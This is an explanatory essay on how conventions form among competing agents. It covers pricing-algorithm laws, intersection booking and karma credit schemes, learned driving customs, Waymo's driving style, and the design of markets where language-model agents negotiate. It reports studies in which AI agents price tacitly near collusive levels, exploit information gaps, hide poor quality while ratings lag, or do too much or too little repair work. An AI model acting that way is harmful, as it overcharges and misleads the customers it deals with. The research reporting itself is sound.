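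Two states changed their laws in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies in any industry to pricing methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

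New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that gathers data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on its recommendations breaks the law, and prosecutors don't have to show that the landlords agreed with each other.

Neither law clearly covers the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment. New York's applies only to housing, and California's ban on shared pricing methods applies only where there is conspiracy or coercion. Two shops that each told their own agent to maximise profit, and let it watch the other's public prices, could end up charging $1.79 without conspiring or coercing anyone.

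## Who gives way when vehicles or travellers compete for the road?

When two cars reach a crossing together, one of them has to wait, so the loss falls on one of the two rather than on outsiders, as it does on buyers when sellers keep prices high. The firms in the two-vehicle lane fell into a pattern by accident. Some engineers have instead proposed explicit rules for who waits, and others have tried to teach cars the customs that local drivers already follow. Most of this work has been done only in simulation.

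| Way of deciding | Who goes first | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The car that books first | Simulation |
| Auction at the crossing | The car that bids the most money | Simulation |
| Toll lane | Anyone who pays the toll | Real roads |
| Karma scheme | The car that bids the most credits | Simulation, plus a laboratory experiment with no traffic in it |
| Learned local custom | Whoever the custom favours | Simulation |
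| Robotaxi driving style | Depends on the company's software and other drivers' reactions | Real roads |

### Booking a crossing

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed that self-driving cars book their way across. A computer at the crossing, called the intersection manager, divides the road surface into a grid of tiles and handles each car as follows:

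1. The approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager simulates the car's path over the tiles, moment by moment.
3. If the path never needs a tile that another car has already booked for that moment, the manager confirms the booking. Otherwise it refuses.
4. A refused car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a booking.

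Suppose a northbound car has booked a tile from 5.0 to 5.4 seconds past eight o'clock, and an eastbound car would reach the same tile at 5.2 seconds. The manager refuses the eastbound car's request, so that car slows slightly, asks for the tile at 5.6 seconds and gets it. Neither car stops. If a message goes missing, a car loses time but doesn't crash, because it stays out of the intersection until it receives a confirmation.

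In simulations of a crossing with three lanes in each direction, the average delay was at most about 0.35 seconds, even in heavy traffic. Dresner and Stone report that bookings can cut delay about a hundredfold compared with traffic lights.

Dresner and Stone's first version sometimes left the car at the front of a queue stranded. Cars behind it expected to speed up soon, so they booked tiles it needed, then had to cancel because they couldn't get past it. Meanwhile, other cars made new bookings that blocked it again. Dresner and Stone largely fixed this by having the manager estimate each car's distance from the crossing. After refusing a car, the manager also refuses cars further back in the same lane until one nearer the crossing has a booking.

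People who drive themselves can't make bookings. A mixed version of the system keeps traffic lights for them and lets a self-driving car pass a red light if it has a booking. With half the cars automated, human drivers waited no longer than at ordinary lights. With only 5% of cars driven by people, Dresner and Stone switched to a pattern that gives one lane at a time a green light. This cut the average delay sharply, but human drivers waited much longer than everyone else, and in light traffic they waited longer than at ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to the other 95% far outweighs these longer waits. But the last people driving themselves, who would wait longest, may well be those who can't afford to switch.

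First come, first served also gives no priority to urgent trips. Dresner and Stone's system makes an exception only for emergency vehicles, which add a special flag to their requests. Dresner and Stone note that this would need safeguards, such as a secret key, to stop ordinary cars from using the flag.

### Paying to go first

The same temptation to exaggerate would defeat any system that relied on asking people how rushed they were. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, using a 1980 theorem by Hylland about a single decision with at least three possible outcomes. If a rule for making that decision never gives anyone a reason to lie, and never passes up a change that would help someone and hurt nobody, then it amounts to picking a person at random and giving that person what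 they want.

Charging money avoids this result because exaggerating then costs something. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), by Vasirani and Ossowski, adds an auction to Dresner and Stone's booking system. In such auctions, as *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes them, each car bids for the space and time it needs. Cars whose paths don't conflict all go, and where paths conflict, the highest bidder goes first. The crossing is safe as long as the losers accept that they have to wait.

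In one type of auction, only the cars at the front of each lane bid for the next slot. In another, cars further back can add money to help the front car win, since they can't move until it does. Auctions for combinations of slots are harder to run, because finding the winning set among many bids can take an impractical amount of computing.

Now take two cars that reach a crossing at the same moment. One carries a rich passenger who is in no hurry, and the other carries a poor passenger who is late for a shift. Whoever goes second loses a minute. Suppose we could measure on one scale how much a minute and a dollar matter to each of them:

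| | Rich passenger, no hurry | Poor passenger, late for a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the minute | 1 | 5 |
| Importance of a dollar | 0.5 | 5 |
| Highest bid | $2 | $1 |

Each passenger's highest bid is how much the minute matters to them divided by how much a dollar matters to them. The rich passenger's car bids $2 and wins, although the minute matters five times as much to the other passenger. A different payment rule would not help. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the rich passenger still goes first and pays $1.

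An economist might suggest that the winner should pay the loser, but the payment may not make up for the delay, because people may be able to pay much less to go first than they would need to be paid to wait. If the rich passenger paid the poor passenger $1.50, he would still be 50 cents better off, and she would get more than the $1 she was willing to pay. But $1 may be all she could spare, and if arriving late costs her an hour's wages, $1.50 doesn't make up for it.

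Similar objections have slowed the use of charges on real roads. William Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing in 1952, for New York's subway, but Manhattan did not begin charging drivers until January 2025. Elokda and colleagues report that opponents worried about poorer people who depend on driving in from the outer boroughs, and that the peak toll began at $9 instead of the proposed $15. Express lanes that drivers can pay to use, as in California, have met less opposition because the ordinary lanes beside them are free, though they have still been nicknamed "Lexus lanes".

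### Credits that money can't buy

The two firms in the lane might take turns, but two cars that meet at a city crossing will probably never meet again, so the one that waits can't expect the other to return the favour. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way for a different car to return it. Each car has credits, called karma. When two cars meet, each bids some of its credits. The higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. Nobody can buy credits, so a car earns them only by waiting.

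Suppose the two passengers' cars each start with 10 credits. The rich passenger is in no hurry, so his car bids nothing. The poor passenger's car bids 4, goes first and gives his car the 4 credits, leaving her with 6 and him with 14. A week later he is late for a flight and meets another car whose passenger has time to spare. His car can now bid 5 or 6 credits without running low, and his wealth has made no difference on either day.

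But the poor passenger can't do this every morning, because two wins at 4 credits each leave her with only 2. Her bid therefore shows how much a minute matters to her today compared with her other days, and the system never has to compare her needs with anyone else's. When a trip isn't urgent, she does better to wait and save her credits. Elokda and colleagues describe this as people playing "against their future selves".

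To predict how self-interested cars would bid, Censi and colleagues looked for an equilibrium in which no car can do better by changing only its own bidding, and the distribution of balances across the population stays the same over time. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) proved that such an equilibrium always exists in their version of the model. They left open whether there is only one, and whether people or software would learn to reach it. If there are several, the going rate for an urgent crossing would be partly a convention, since 4 credits might be normal in one city and 7 in another.

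Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars, each in a hurry at half of its meetings. A hurried car lost 3 points when it had to wait, and an unhurried car lost nothing. If a coin decides who waits, the average loss is 1.5 points per meeting. An all-knowing controller would delay a hurried car only when both were in a hurry, which halves the average loss to 0.75. The karma scheme came very close to this controller when cars weighted a loss at their next meeting at 85% of a loss now. It also spread the delays more evenly, because the controller ignored who had waited before.

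The scheme does much worse when cars bid without considering the future. They bid everything they have whenever they are in a hurry, and often have nothing left for the next time.

In *CARMA*, Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022) simulated 9,000 commuters passing through a bottleneck where a fast lane had a fifth of the capacity. Commuters bid credits for the fast lane each morning, and at the end of the day the system shared out equally the credits the winners had spent. The number of credits needed to enter the lane rose towards the most popular arrival time, much as an ideal toll would, although nobody set it.

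In one test, a fifth of the commuters had high incomes and valued their time at six times as much money as the rest did. The average waits in the queue were roughly as follows:

| | Low-income commuters | High-income commuters |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Ideal toll | 37 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Karma | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The toll and the karma scheme cut the overall average by the same amount, about 20%. But under the toll, high-income commuters took the whole fast lane and low-income commuters gained nothing, while under karma both groups gained equally. The comparison leaves out what a city might do with the toll revenue. If the city gave the money to low-income commuters, or spent it on buses they use, they could gain from the toll too.

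In another test, all commuters valued their time equally on average, but some were relaxed on most days and desperate on a rare few, while others had the same moderate urgency every day. Karma helped everyone. The first group benefited most, even though they queued for longer, because they saved their credits for mornings when they were desperate. The toll did not help commuters with constant urgency, who never used the fast lane.

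The 2025 paper makes a more general case for karma. It shows that in many settings the equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's long-run gains together instead of adding them up. This is closely related to the Nash bargaining solution with equal weights. Counting one person's gains twice as much doubles every possible product, so the best outcome stays the same. Nobody therefore has to decide whether a rich person's minute is worth more than a poor person's.

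### Hoarders, spare accounts and side deals

In one of the *CARMA* simulations, 2% of commuters wanted to travel before the rush began. They never needed to bid, but they received the same share of credits as everyone else each evening, so over time they tended to collect all the credits in the system. Elokda and colleagues fixed this by giving no share to anyone who held more than 30 credits, three times the average. The cap had almost no effect on traffic.

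Patient bidders also build up larger balances. In the crossing model, half the cars were far-sighted and half were short-sighted. The far-sighted cars bid slightly less each time, saved up considerably more credits and went first a little more often. A tax of 0.005 times the square of the balance evened this out. The tax takes 0.5 credits from a car with 10 credits and 4.5 from a car with 30.

Elokda and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences in strategic skill. For cars that run on software, wealth could then matter again, because a rich passenger who can't buy credits might still buy a better bidding agent. A karma tax would limit that advantage but wouldn't remove its cause.

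Someone who registers two accounts could collect two shares of the daily payout. Wealthy travellers in China did something similar when cities restricted driving by licence plate, buying extra cars to get around the rule. Tying each account to a person instead of a vehicle could prevent this. So could paying each bid directly to the car that waited, because an idle account would then earn nothing. But under direct payment, cars that care only about the present all bid everything, and a single car ends up holding all the credits at any one time. The other cars have nothing to bid, so when two of them meet, chance decides which goes first. The shared payout avoids this problem.

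Direct payment would also make it easier to sell credits on the side. Two drivers could arrange to meet at a quiet crossing, where one bids 10 against the other's zero and hands over 10 credits in return for cash. Paying bids into a common pot prevents this, but it doesn't stop a taxi company from spending its fleet's credits on passengers who pay a higher fare. Giving the credits to passengers instead of vehicles would stop that, but the system would then have to know who was in each car.

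Newcomers who start with no credits will lose to anyone who bids until they have waited often enough or received enough payouts. Giving them the average balance would let people gain by opening new accounts, and visitors could spend everything before they leave. A small starting balance that grows with the daily payout would reduce both problems, provided that nobody could easily open a second account.

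The hardest objection is that some people are in a hurry more often than others. Elokda and colleagues tested this by making a tenth of the cars urgent half the time and the rest urgent a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent cars went first in 44% of their meetings, compared with 51% for the others. A controller that always served the more urgent car would have let the frequently urgent cars go first 68% of the time. Elokda and colleagues count this as a strength, because nobody gets more of the road by being permanently impatient. But the system also treats a nurse on call the same as someone who always leaves home late. A city could give nurses extra credits, though it would then have to decide who deserved them.

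Commuters may also find bidding credits every morning too confusing. The *CARMA* paper acknowledges that the scheme is harder to implement than its rivals and less intuitive for commuters. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes a first experiment with human subjects, who competed in random pairs on a task that wasn't presented as a traffic problem. The paper recommends further experiments designed around particular uses, including traffic, before anyone introduces karma in the real world.

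Software agents may be a more natural place to start using karma. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) used credits to decide which of two simulated agents should change its route when their paths conflicted. The scheme was about as efficient as established methods and shared the burden more fairly, but the study did not explore limits on balances or periodic resets. The closest thing to karma in actual use is a system in which food banks in the United States bid for donated food with shares they receive for that purpose. Elokda and colleagues describe it as a major success.

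### Learning which side the locals drive on

All these schemes depend on somebody being able to install new rules. A self-driving car in ordinary traffic has to fit in with the customs already there, and self-play, a common way of training software, can teach it the wrong ones. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself until they coordinate well. If several conventions would work equally well, the copies settle on one by chance, and it may not be the one people use.

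Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to move around a simulated town laid out on a grid. Agents scored 1 point for each destination reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Each group did well on its own, but an agent from a left-driving group scored badly among nine from a right-driving group because the convention it had learned clashed with theirs.

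The remedy was to show the agent a few examples of local driving while it trained. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the goal of training from reward alone to

reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the observed examples and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would do what the local driver did, *a*, in the same situation, *s*. The weight λ sets how much the examples count. The second term is largest when the agent would behave as the locals do.

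Twenty examples, two from each local driver, were enough for the agent to tell whether the locals drove on the left or the right, and it learned the rest through practice. An agent that only imitated those examples drove badly, because 20 moves are far too few to learn how to steer around a town. The method works because the local drivers already coordinate with each other, so the agent has to choose only among patterns that would be stable, which are far fewer than the possible ways to drive.

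A little data also helps when self-play tends to find a worse convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of the stag hunt, in which two agents could forage safely alone or hunt together for a larger reward. Agents trained only by self-play never learned to hunt together, because early in training their partners rarely joined the hunt, so hunting wasn't worthwhile. When training included a moderate number of examples from agents that did hunt, they often learned to hunt too. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that the examples widen the range of starting points from which training leads to the existing convention.

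In these games, an agent that knew the convention gained nothing by breaking it. Lerer and Peysakhovich left conflicts of interest for later work, so their results don't show how a car should learn a custom that makes it wait more than its share. A car that copied local drivers would also preserve their unequal customs. If they always made cyclists give way, the car would probably do the same.

### How hard should a robotaxi push?

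Real drivers' customs also include breaking the law, which makes it more awkward for self-driving cars to adopt them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used to avoid this problem by driving very cautiously. Its cars stopped at every stop sign and waited patiently at junctions, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). Passengers and other road users complained that the cars hesitated too long when merging and sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles.

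By December 2025, however, Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). The article reports that they will now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One person heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a stop sign without fully stopping. EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit* reports that the Journal also documented illegal U-turns. In the EVMagz article, Waymo's Chris Ludwick explains that the company wanted its cars to stop disrupting traffic.

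Critics think this puts safety at risk. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls it a bizarre move for a company whose main selling point is safety. So far the crash figures don't support this worry. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 shows 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. The figure in December 2025 was 91%, based on 100 million miles, so most of the miles in the newer analysis are recent and the record has not worsened. However, neither analysis isolates the effect of the driving style, because the company made other changes to its software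 and routes over the same period.

It is much less clear how human drivers have adapted. Crash figures don't show this, because there is no crash when a driver cuts in front of a robotaxi and it brakes in time. If a robotaxi always waits, like the uphill vehicle in the lane, other drivers can learn to go first. They will learn quickly when the car is easy to recognise and every car in the fleet behaves the same way. By making its fleet more assertive, Waymo is in effect trying to get those drivers to wait.

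A robotaxi can do this only to a limited extent, because it has to remain able to avoid a crash, and everyone around it knows that it will. It can't commit itself like the driver in Schelling's game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. A driver willing to take a small risk can still gain by pushing in, however confidently the robotaxi moves off.

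## How can the design of a market change which conventions form?

A marketplace operator can change the conditions that every agent in the market faces, while a robotaxi company can change only how its own cars drive. The operator can change what information each agent has, which agent speaks first, what each can prove and how much each can spend. Nearly all the evidence on these changes comes from single encounters, so it shows how agents first react to a rule but not which conventions they would settle on after many deals under it.

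### What agents know about each other

A platform that knows both sides' limits could publish them to try to help agents find good deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent models. In one test, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one item, and each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its ask, the pair traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was lower than its ask.

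Some agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while others saw every exact value and cost. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

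Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs would have produced over 99% of the possible gain if they had all traded. But some pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With exact figures, sellers set prices further above their costs whichever model they ran, and buyers bid further below their values with all but one model.

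For example, in the van market, if the owner's agent doesn't know what the hirer would pay, it may ask for $70, a little above its $60 minimum, and the hirer's agent may bid $90. They trade at $80. If both agents know that the hirer would pay $100 and the owner would accept $60, the owner's agent may ask for $90 and the hirer's may bid $70, so there is no deal and the $40 surplus is lost. Knowing the exact figures turns the auction into something like the Nash demand game, in which many prices would be stable but the agents have no shared expectation about which to name. A convention such as "meet in the middle" would solve the problem, and agents that met repeatedly might develop one. Erdogan and colleagues' agents played each auction once, at a low reasoning setting, so the losses may shrink with practice or more thought.

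In bargaining, where an agent can respond to an offer, exact figures instead made deals far more lopsided. With four messages per negotiation, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 93% of the time when they saw both limits, compared with 70% when they knew only whether a deal was possible. But the average fairness score fell from the equivalent of a 70–30 split to about 94–6.

Exact figures help most when the hard part is finding a good deal. In a third test, two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. With ten kinds, exact values raised the gains of GPT-5.1 agents from 64% to 80% of the maximum, and eight other models improved too. A platform can also give the figures to a mediator instead of the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues had a separate copy of the model propose an exchange that both agents could accept or refuse. With exact values, this brought the total gains close to the maximum. However,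 the mediator's goal was the largest total, which doesn't determine how the gains are divided, and whoever runs the mediator learns every principal's limit.

Disclosure to one side mostly helps that side. In auctions with four of the models, giving exact figures only to buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to sellers increased it. A platform that sells such data to whoever pays most would therefore be selling bargaining power. Publishing the data to everyone is also risky, because public prices let the German petrol stations' software match each other's cuts. *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the flow of information while agents interact, which might let a platform withdraw a disclosure that had started to help one side collude.

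### Who speaks first, and how fast

Many agents accept the first tolerable offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions and paid for the proposal they preferred. The first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third hardly ever won. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, but the first proposal still won 60% of the time and the third 13%.

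Accepting the first offer harms a customer only when a better one would have arrived later. Another result from Bansal and colleagues suggests that this happens. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals.

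These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also settle quickly. In *PrefBench* (2026), three models acted as sellers in 7,500 negotiations each, with several rounds available. Kimi K2.6 closed all of its negotiations in the first round, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus closed about 99% or more of theirs. All three earned far less than a simple rule that lowered the price gradually. A transcript in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows a similar mistake. An untrained seller's agent pursued the buyer that had opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never spoke to another that could have paid $40. After training, the agent quoted its list price to all three buyers before choosing one.

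Agents do better when they see their options side by side. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 chose based on the hotels themselves, and 21 of those clearly favoured lower prices. The stronger models in Microsoft's market also chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results. However, in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that a milder bias remains, with shopping agents still choosing the first option shown too often.

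A platform could use this difference by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together in random order. Businesses that had paid for faster systems would lose their advantage over slower ones. Customers would wait a minute, which hardly matters when booking a van for Saturday.

Without such a rule, a habit on one side could become a convention on both sides. If hirers' agents take the first acceptable offer, an owner does best to answer instantly with a price just low enough to be accepted, since cutting it further wins no extra business. Once every owner does this, a hirer's agent that waits finds nothing cheaper, so it has no reason to wait.

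The platform can also decide who names the first price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer posted in a market pulled later offers towards it, even those from the other side of the market, where agents had no need to match or beat it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower average prices when the buyer opened. In the supply-contract negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.91 when buyers opened and 0.16 when sellers did. The 0.91 probably overstates the effect of the opening offer, because buyers who need more both ask for more and end up with more.

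Making the first offer matters most when there are few chances to reply. With exact figures and only one offer allowed, sellers running GPT-5.1 took 97% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. In the van market, those shares would mean prices of about $99 and $60. With the shares Erdogan and colleagues found when they allowed six messages, the prices would be about $90 and $73. A platform that wants to favour neither side could therefore allow more rounds or have the two sides alternate who opens from one deal to the next. Longer talks don't even out the split for every model, though. Sellers running Grok 4.7 still took 99% of the surplus when they opened with six messages available.

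### What agents can prove

Shopping agents respond to claims that nobody has checked. Buecheler and colleagues added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of sentence, and with each kind, agents chose the product with the sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to cancel this advantage ranged from only 1.6% for the weakest kind to 21.4% for the strongest. On an $80 van, the strongest would let an owner charge about $17 more before losing the advantage, whether or not the claim was true.

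Proof could remove that advantage, but it has to address the right doubt. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows this with a model in which both principals give their agents a fairness rule. The owner promises to leave the hirer a share η of what the van is worth to the hirer, so its agent charges

(1 − η) × *m*ˢ,

where *m*ˢ is the owner's agent's estimate of that worth. The hirer requires a share σ, so its agent pays at most

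(1 − σ) × *m*ᴮ,

where *m*ᴮ is its own estimate. They can trade only if the first amount is no greater than the second.

Suppose both principals choose 20%. The owner's agent estimates from heavy weekend bookings that the van is worth $100 to the hirer. The hirer's agent estimates $90 from its own delivery schedule. The owner's agent asks for $80, but the hirer's agent will pay at most $72. The deal fails even though both agents followed the same rule honestly and any price between $60 and $72 would have satisfied the hirer's rule and covered the owner's minimum.

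| Why the deal fails | Owner's price | Hirer's limit | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' estimates differ ($100 and $90) | $80 | $72 | Proof of the signal, meaning the data behind the owner's estimate |
| Both estimate $100, but the hirer demands 30% because it fears overcharging | $80 | $70 | Proof of the mandate, and that the agent followed it |
| Both estimate $100, but the hirer wants 30% in any case | $80 | $70 | Neither |

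In the first case, the owner's agent could show its booking data. If the hirer's agent then raised its estimate to $100, its limit would rise to $80 and they could trade. Proof that the owner's agent had kept to its 20% rule would not help, because the hirer's agent would still think $80 was too much.

In the second case, the estimates agree and the problem is distrust. The owner can prove that it gave its agent a 20% rule, but that doesn't show that the agent used it. The owner also needs proof of execution, which shows that the rule produced this price. The hirer could then safely lower its demand from 30% to 20%, and they would trade at $80.

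Without proof, a market can settle into a convention where sellers charge whatever they can and buyers protect themselves with strict limits. In a numerical example, Xie shows that proof can move both sides to restrained prices and looser limits, which raises the seller's payoff by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. He chose the numbers to show that such a shift is possible, and nobody has yet tested the model on real agents.

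The hirer can also lose from proof. Suppose the owner's agent would have settled for $72, but can get $80 for the same van by proving that weekend vans are scarce. The hirer pays $8 more, and no extra deal takes place. Sellers therefore have a reason to pay for this kind of proof even when it creates no value. They have less reason to pay for proof that a rule restrains their agents, because much of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer need to check. A marketplace could correct this by requiring proof of the rule and leaving proof of the estimate optional. The hirer's agent could also prove its $72 limit without revealing its $90 estimate, which would help if the owner's rule set a maximum price rather than an exact one.

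### Equal budgets

Information and proof do little to help a user who can't afford to bid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agents the same amount of a special currency to spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. He judged the result by an envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets pass this test when everyone faces the same prices and can buy as much or as little as they like, because anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it. People still end up with different things, but since they started with equal budgets, the differences reflect what they wanted.

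Equal budgets can produce a result that is fair but wasteful. In an example from *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021), one agent would gain 1 point from the whole of a resource and another would gain 99. Equal budgets give each agent half, for a total of 50 points, while giving everything to the second would produce 99. Some goods also can't be divided. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (2017) shows that if there is only one item, someone gets nothing even when budgets are almost equal, because an agent with 101 credits could always outbid one with 100.

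Outside money makes this worse, and how much worse depends on where the extra credits come from. Suppose three firms are competing for 12 hours of fast charging. Each has 100 credits to spend and wants as many hours as possible.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| A buys all of B's credits for dollars | 8 hours | None, but has A's dollars | 4 hours |
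| The platform sells A 300 new credits for dollars | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

When A buys credits from B, both agree to the trade and C loses nothing, but if poorer firms regularly sell their credits, access to hours again depends on money. When the platform sells new credits, the price of an hour doubles from 25 to 50 credits, and B and C lose half their hours without agreeing to the sale. The platform earns dollars from each sale, so it has a reason to keep selling.

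Tomašev and colleagues suggest regulating the currency's exchange, possibly with people overseeing it, rather than sealing the currency off completely, because agents will still need to deal with ordinary businesses. Equal budgets remove the most direct advantage of wealth, but they acknowledge that a better agent may still bid more skilfully with the same budget. The karma schemes for road traffic have this problem too. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that people without agents would be left out.

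### Seeding a better convention

A designer can also try to move a group directly by adding agents that always follow the better pattern. In the example of the two hire firms that could reveal or withhold their booking schedules, an agent that reveals gets nothing if its partner withholds, so it does better by revealing only if more than two-thirds of the agents it meets reveal too. The designer would have to add enough revealing agents to pass that threshold.

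The designer therefore has to get more than that share of agents to disclose information to turn a secretive group into an open one. A data broker that profits from secrecy needs only a little over a third of the agents to withhold information to make an open group secretive again. The critical masses measured for language models vary so widely that either the designer or the broker would have to test the actual agents first.

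Changing the payoffs can cost a platform less than adding agents. Suppose two agents that reveal to each other get 4 points each, and the platform guarantees 1.5 points to any agent that reveals alone. Revealing then earns more than withholding once more than a third of agents reveal, so the broker now needs more than two-thirds to withhold. The platform pays out only while some agents still withhold, but it has to keep the guarantee in force even after everyone reveals, or the old thresholds return.

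Defaults can have the same effect without any committed agents. Suppose a platform supplies software that reveals schedules unless the owner changes a setting. If more than two-thirds of firms leave the setting alone, the rest have a reason to reveal their schedules too. But a large retailer could also use defaults to its own advantage, by giving its suppliers free negotiating software that asks for a small share by default.

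Dividing a surplus works in much the same way. In the game where each side demands 30%, 50% or 70%, suppose the van market has settled on an even split at $80. One rich hirer accounts for just over 40% of all hires, and its agents start demanding 70%, which means a price of $72. If owners' agents can't tell hirers apart, they now earn more by demanding 30% from everyone. Until they adjust, the rich hirer loses a $20 gain on every failed deal, but afterwards it saves $8 on every hire. A firm can wait for that only if it has the reserves to cover the losses and doesn't need a van urgently.

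The even split is easier to restore than to break, because hirers' agents go back to demanding half once about 29% of owners hold out for half. But each owner that holds out gives up a guaranteed $12 per deal in the meantime, which small owners may not be able to afford. To help them, a designer could cover those losses or run a few vans of its own that never rent for less than $80.

### Reputation and penalties

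Seeding works only if the better pattern is stable once the seeds are gone. If each agent would still gain by breaking it, as when a seller can overcharge unnoticed, the designer needs to attach lasting consequences to breaking it. A reputation record does this by letting future partners react to past conduct.

In the repeated version of Xie's model, an offer above the buyer's limit damages the relationship even if the buyer refuses it. Suppose one such offer raises the "distance" between buyer and seller from 1 to 1.5. The seller's profit from that buyer is divided by the distance, so it falls by a third and then gradually recovers. A patient seller keeps its prices down to avoid this. Human customers seem to react similarly. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts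 placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. A buying agent would do the same only if its operator stored the history and instructed the agent to take it into account.

The threat also disappears if a seller can return under a new name. A platform can prevent this by charging a deposit for each new account, but a large firm will barely notice a deposit that keeps a small newcomer out. Delayed ratings also weaken the threat. The simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) includes "blind" rounds, in which a seller can hide poor quality because ratings have not yet arrived.

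Reputation can also push sellers from doing too little work to doing too much. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sellers that know better than their customers what the customers need, as a garage does. Without a reputation system, sellers given no particular social goal were 5.7 percentage points more likely to plan too small a repair for a big problem, and sellers told to care about the total gain were 7.4 points more likely. But with reputation, this second group did more unnecessary work. This is probably because customers notice too small a repair when the car breaks down again, but can't detect too large a repair because the car runs well.

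A fine must be large enough to make up for the misconduct that goes undetected. If an owner's agent gains $8 by breaking its promised rule and the platform catches one case in ten, the fine must be more than $80. Fines that large make mistakes expensive. A small owner might concede too readily for fear of a wrongful fine, while a large one could treat the occasional fine as a running cost. Leaving punishment to the agents looks even riskier, since it lowered contributions among several of the small models that Bin Tareaf tested.

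Whoever decides what the record counts also influences which convention it supports. A platform that ranks owners by how often they keep their promises rewards honest ones. If it instead ranks them by how often their negotiations end in a deal, an owner that accepts $65 will rise above one that holds out for $80. Owners would learn to accept lower prices, and hirers would get cheaper vans without making threats. A large hirer might well pay the platform to adopt the second ranking, and could describe it as a measure of good service.

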